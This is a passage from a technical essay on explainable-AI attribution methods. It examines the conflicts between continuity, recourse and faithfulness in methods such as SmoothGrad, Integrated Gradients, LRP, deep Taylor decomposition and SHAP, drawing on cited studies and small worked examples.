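Then some continuous model has no attribution method that is both continuous and recourse sensitive. The proof replaces the parabola with a flat-bottomed valley, which stays at the low value up to ¾δ from its centre and reaches the high value at ⅞δ. With δ = 1.2, the flat part runs from −0.9 to 0.9. Again, only moving right works at 0.3, and only moving left works at −0.3. For inputs with many features, the valley runs along the segment.

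The theorem shows only that such models exist. A linear classifier is not one of them if people simply want the favourable class. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, because it arises whenever the region where moving left provides recourse partly overlaps the region where moving right does. They argue from the shape of functions and do not measure how often the problem occurs in trained models.

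They also give an exact condition for a single feature. Leaving aside people who are already satisfied, a continuous method exists if and only if each person can be assigned a direction that works for them without the group moving left touching the group moving right. In the parabola example with a limit below 1, people who cannot be helped lie between the two groups.

### Where familiar methods fail

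With unlimited noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad is always continuous. For f(x) = x², its score is 2x, which gives the right direction everywhere except at x = 0, where the score is zero. This also causes a problem for people near that point. Those at 0.001 and −0.001 get nearly equal scores, 0.002 and −0.002, but opposite advice. The usual reason for wanting continuity in this setting is that similar people should get similar options, which continuous scores do not guarantee.

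Integrated Gradients fails over a much wider range. Fokkema and colleagues take the bell-shaped curve f(x) = e^(−x²) and suppose that people want to lower f by some factor. With a baseline of zero, the score is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. At x = 2 the score is −0.98, which suggests decreasing x. But if x can change by at most 1.2, decreasing it can only raise f, from 0.02 to as much as 0.53. The score correctly gives the difference from the baseline's prediction, but it doesn't show which direction lowers f. With one feature, Integrated Gradients is continuous, because the score is f(x) minus the baseline's prediction. It is not continuous in general, as its jump on max(x₁, x₂) shows, although Fokkema and colleagues describe it as always continuous.

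A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input that would get the desired decision, and the difference between that input and the actual one serves as the attribution. This method always provides recourse if recourse exists, so its attributions must be discontinuous for some models. Suppose a model with two features rejects everyone inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Someone at (0.01, 0) gets the attribution (0.99, 0), and someone at (−0.01, 0) gets (−0.99, 0). At the centre, all points on the circle are equally close, and no choice among them makes the attribution continuous there.

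The test of LIME and SHAP uses a model that automatically checks profile pictures. The model computes the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and accepts the picture if the result exceeds about 5,961, or a difference of about 77 grey levels. This is the same parabola as before, with the brightness difference as x. In one rejected picture, darkening the background would have helped, but every method gave all pixels the same score. The score was zero for the gradient methods, slightly negative for SHAP, and large and positive for one version of LIME. Changing the brightness of every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged, so none of these heatmaps offered recourse. In another rejected picture, the gradient methods and a second version of LIME pointed in a helpful direction.

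### Ways around the theorem

One response is to accept jumps in explanations if they are rare. For counterfactual explanations in ordinary classification, the jumps occur at points with more than one closest solution, and these points have zero volume. Fokkema and colleagues object that everyone near such a point has a neighbour who gets very different advice, and that in extreme cases everyone could be near one.

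Another is to restrict the model. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside the set, then each rejected person has exactly one closest accepted input. The counterfactual explanation is then both recourse sensitive and continuous, with a global Lipschitz bound of 1 in L2 distance, a standard property of projections onto convex sets. The accepted inputs in the parabola example lie in two separate pieces, so the result does not apply there.

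Changing the features can also help. The parabola is linear in z = x², so "increase z" is correct advice for everyone. For the profile pictures, the equivalent advice is to increase the contrast, with the person choosing between a lighter and a darker background.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. In the parabola example, people between −0.2 and 0.2 would see both options, and everyone else who needs help would see one. They propose measuring continuity for sets with hemi-continuity or the Hausdorff distance, which is small only if every member of each set has a close match in the other. Returning sets would still not give continuity under the Hausdorff distance, because the option of moving right has to disappear somewhere between 0.3 and −0.3, and that causes a jump. A one-sided form of continuity, which lets options disappear but doesn't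 let a distant new one appear suddenly, would allow these sets. Someone close to either limit may then lose an option after a small change, but their advice never reverses.

If none of these is possible, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before continuity, because recourse is the purpose of the explanation in this setting. The theorem is irrelevant to a heatmap that nobody reads as advice. For instance, the z⁺ scores of deep Taylor decomposition are never negative, so someone who used them as directions for recourse could only raise features. This isn't a problem when the heatmap is meant to show which pixels contributed to the label "boat".

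### Heatmaps that ignore the later layers

An explanation can be useless for recourse and still be faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what the model uses. But the propagation rules that do well on continuity also have trouble with faithfulness. *When Explanations Lie*, by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), applies a test that Adebayo and co-authors proposed two years earlier. The test replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checks whether the heatmaps change. They should change, because the later layers determine the prediction.

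The study tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 classifier on 200 validation images, and compared heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For deep Taylor decomposition and several versions of LRP, the similarity stayed close to 1 even after the randomisation had reached the convolutional layers. Guided backpropagation and pattern attribution also failed the test. The heatmaps from DeepLIFT and gradient × input did change.

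A second test leaves the trained network intact and applies each method to a randomly chosen class. The methods that had failed the first test produced almost the same heatmap as for the correct class, while the other methods' heatmaps for the two classes had similarities between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z⁺ rule gave practically the same heatmap for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

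### How the z⁺ rule loses the class

The z⁺ rule passes relevance down through a layer by multiplying it by a table of fractions. None of the fractions is negative, and each neuron's fractions sum to 1. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, that neuron A passes on its relevance in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3, and that neuron B does so in the proportions 0.4 and 0.6. The table below follows one unit of relevance from each, with the same fractions in every layer:

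| Layers passed | Starting from A | Starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer leaves only 30 per cent of the difference. After ten layers the two results differ by about 0.000006, so the map no longer shows where the relevance started. *When Explanations Lie* proves that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into the same pattern, and only the overall size of the pattern varies.

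The study also measured the effect directly. It sent random relevance vectors back through trained networks and computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 for vectors with the same pattern. Nearly all the modified propagation rules reached at least 0.99. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in the small six-layer CIFAR-10 network.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. Gradient × input passes on positive and negative contributions at full strength, so differences can persist or grow. DeepLIFT uses separate formulas for positive and negative relevance but lets each affect the other. In the study, DeepLIFT without that exchange converged like the rest.

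The averaging that erases the class also helps with continuity. A table of non-negative fractions that sum to 1 can never increase the total difference between two relevance vectors as they pass down the network. LRP-0 can, as with the neuron in the max(x₁, x₂) network that multiplied its relevance by 101 and −100. So the z⁺ rule damps erratic changes between neighbouring inputs, but also the difference between "cat" and "dog". The moving-digit experiment could not show this effect on classes because it tracked only one.

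Heatmaps that ignore the class aren't guaranteed to be continuous either. The fractions depend on the activations, so a change to the picture can alter the heatmap through the early layers. This is presumably how Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated z⁺ heatmaps on VGG-16, the same architecture on which those heatmaps ignore the class.

Many users of LRP now combine rules, with LRP-0 in the final dense layers and the z⁺ rule or a similar one in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16 this makes the heatmaps respond to randomisation, though only coarsely, because the dense layers can make one region brighter than another but cannot change the details within it. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the convergence remained.

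### Deep Taylor's reference points

Deep Taylor decomposition has a mathematical derivation, and a defender could argue that a surprising test result should not outweigh it. The derivation expands each layer around a reference point, or root point. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) show in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the choice of these points leads to a dilemma.

If the root points stay fixed while the input moves slightly, the relevance is the gradient multiplied by the distance from the root, plus the relevance of the root. This is essentially gradient × input, which jumps at the borders between linear regions. If the root points move with the input, their derivatives also enter the formula. The theory hardly restricts how they move, so a suitable choice can produce any explanation. The z⁺ rule uses moving root points, so its smooth scores on max(x₁, x₂) come from a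 choice that the theory permits but does not require.

A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on 1,000 random inputs to an untrained three-layer network. With LRP-γ at γ = 1, only 38.7 per cent of the root points had the same gradient as the input, which is a necessary condition for being in the same region. In 13.85 per cent of cases, the network gave the same output at the root point and the input, so moving to the root point explained none of the output. One small random network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but this test does not show how large the errors are in a trained classifier.

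This critique removes a reason to trust the scores without showing that they are wrong. Arras and co-authors had found that z⁺ heatmaps did well at highlighting the objects each question was about in CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about pictures of simple objects, where the correct region is known. They suggested that the convergence might matter mainly in very deep networks.

Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to an accuracy of 93.47 per cent and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap changed considerably when they asked a different question, but not visibly when they explained a wrong answer instead of the right one. They attribute this to the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers. The question therefore influences the activations that direct the relevance, while the answer has almost no influence. A heatmap can highlight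 the correct object and still look the same for the answers "sphere" and "cube".

### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defend LRP by criticising the randomisation test. They compared it with an occlusion test on three ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients on the occlusion test, but guided backpropagation does poorly on the randomisation test.

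One explanation is that the randomisation test rewards noise. Binder and colleagues prove that when two heatmaps are not negatively correlated, their expected structural similarity is lowest if they are uncorrelated. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would therefore do extremely well on the test. A constant map, by contrast, has perfect continuity but fails the randomisation test completely. The noise in gradients improves their score on the randomisation test and reduces their continuity.

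Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap should partly survive randomisation. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can make the lake relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron receives two groups of activations of equal size through random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times as strong as those in the other. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group has about a 3 per cent chance of matching it. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, so similar heatmaps were appropriate.

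They conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This is a good reason not to prefer the gradient to LRP just because the gradient's similarity is lower. It does not answer the criticism of the z⁺ rule, because the random-class test and the cosine measurements in *When Explanations Lie* use the trained network unchanged. Shared irrelevant regions can explain some similarity between the heatmaps for "cat" and "spaniel", but not why they are nearly identical for a photograph that the model could label either way.

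A method could also get this occlusion result while ignoring the class it is explaining. Most ImageNet photographs show a single main object, so a method that highlighted that object for every class would still find the patches that matter most for the predicted label. A better test would use photographs with two objects and run occlusion separately for each class.

### Stability against class sensitivity

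In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), Maess, Montavon and colleagues measure both sides of this problem on the same models. Montavon also led the 2017 paper on continuity. For a given input, the researchers compute a heatmap for every class, divide each heatmap by its sum and use the results as the columns of a matrix. They then compute the matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions.

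Their stability score is 1/σ₁. It is low when the heatmaps contain large positive and negative scores that cancel. Their sensitivity score is √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), and the combined score is the product of the two. If all heatmaps are the same, only σ₁ is above zero and the combined score is 1, its minimum. Two classes and two pixels are enough to show how the scores behave:

| Heatmaps for the two classes | Stability | Sensitivity | Combined |
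|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) and (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

This kind of stability describes a single input, whereas continuity compares similar inputs. For max(x₁, x₂), the normalised scores of gradient × input are (1, 0) on one side of the diagonal and (0, 1) on the other. Their stability is 1 on both sides, even though the scores jump at the diagonal. The two properties are related in practice, since large cancelling scores are often the ones that change erratically.

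Maess and colleagues tested VGG-16 on ImageNet and a small network on MNIST, with 100 images each. Raising γ in LRP-γ made the heatmaps more stable and less sensitive to the class on both networks. More noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. A bound on how much a layer can increase the total absolute relevance helps explain the LRP result:

1 + 2c / (1 − c + γ)

Here c is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions for any neuron in the layer. For the neuron a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) at (1.01, 1.00), c is 0.99. The expression then equals 201 for γ = 0, 19 for γ = 0.1 and 3 for γ = 1. Most of the gain in stability therefore comes from small values of γ, and larger values mainly reduce sensitivity.

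The combined score was best at γ = 0.04 on both networks, but other measures preferred different settings. Entropy, which is low when the relevance is concentrated on few pixels, was one of them:

| Measure | Best γ, ImageNet | Best γ, MNIST | Best SmoothGrad noise, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Entropy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

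On ImageNet, γ = 0.3 scored best on pixel-flipping, yet Maess and colleagues use that setting to illustrate heatmaps with low class sensitivity. This fits the suspicion that pixel-flipping cannot detect low class sensitivity, because it tracks only one class as pixels are removed. The combined score does not favour LRP either. At their best settings on ImageNet, LRP scored 1.24, Integrated Gradients 1.26 and SmoothGrad 1.31.

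Unlike the recourse theorem, these results do not show that the conflict is unavoidable. In the two-pixel example, the first row of the table has both the best stability and the best combined score, because each class depends on a different pixel. The trade-off comes from the settings of LRP and SmoothGrad, and a method built differently might avoid it.

### Whether smoother explanations are less faithful

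Whether continuity conflicts with faithfulness depends partly on the definition of faithfulness. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts similar explanations for similar inputs among the criteria for a faithful method, so the two cannot conflict by definition. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats faithfulness and robustness as separate quantities and computes explanations that balance them. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One measure tests only whether the scores sum to the change in the prediction, so any method that satisfies completeness passes.

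A small calculation shows what balancing involves. On max(x₁, x₂), the gradient gives x₁ a score of 1 just on one side of the diagonal and 0 just on the other. Call the balanced scores r and r′, and choose them to minimise

(r − 1)² + r′² + λ(r − r′)²

The first two terms penalise departures from the gradient, and the last penalises the difference between neighbours. With λ = 0 the scores are 1 and 0, with λ = 1 they are 0.67 and 0.33, and with λ = 10 they are 0.52 and 0.48. Increasing λ therefore makes the scores more continuous but moves them further from the gradient. As with SmoothGrad, this makes them less faithful only for someone who cares about very small changes in the input.

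Experiments disagree on whether smoothing explanations makes them less faithful. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a survey, reports a 2020 finding that smoothing gradient attributions did so. NoiseGrad improved continuity without reducing faithfulness. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, which smooths explanations using sampling and a statistical test. MeTFA slightly lowered the faithfulness of some methods on the usual measures but raised it significantly on new measures designed to be robust to noise. The paper interprets this as a sign that the unsmoothed explanations included fragile features. That may be right, but results on a measure introduced alongside a smoothing method are weak evidence for that method, and a faithful explanation should include any fragile features the model uses.

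There is also a theoretical reason why too much variation can harm faithfulness. Suppose a model responds identically to some change at two neighbouring inputs, but the scores predict a response of 0 at one input and 1 at the other. At least one prediction must be wrong by 0.5 or more. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* proves more generally that if an explanation varies much more than its model, the difference in variation sets a lower bound on the explanation's worst error in the neighbourhood. The bound does not imply that the gradient is unfaithful on max(x₁, x₂), because the model's response to tiny changes also switches at the diagonal.

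*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further and argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. The bound supports only a weaker claim, that needless variation causes errors. Removing that variation does not remove other errors. For example, a constant map gives every input the same attribution scores, but those scores can still be wrong.

Some apparent conflicts come from the continuity test itself. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that current tests largely ignore differences in the model's outputs, so researchers can mistake a weakness of the network for a weakness of the attribution method. They propose a new definition of similar inputs and use a generative network to produce such inputs.

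Combining continuity and faithfulness into one number can also hide low faithfulness. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures robustness and fidelity separately on the same model, then takes a weighted average called a trust score. With equal weights, an explainer that always returns the same attribution scores gets 1 for robustness. If its fidelity is 0.2, its trust score is 0.6, the same as for an explainer that gets 0.6 on both.

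The framework's treatment of all-zero explanations makes this worse. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees, sometimes gives every feature a score of zero on overfitted models. To avoid dividing by zero, the framework adds 10⁻¹⁰ to every score before scaling the scores to sum to 1, which makes an all-zero explanation uniform. If the explainer also returns only zeros for the perturbed copies, the robustness score is a perfect 1.
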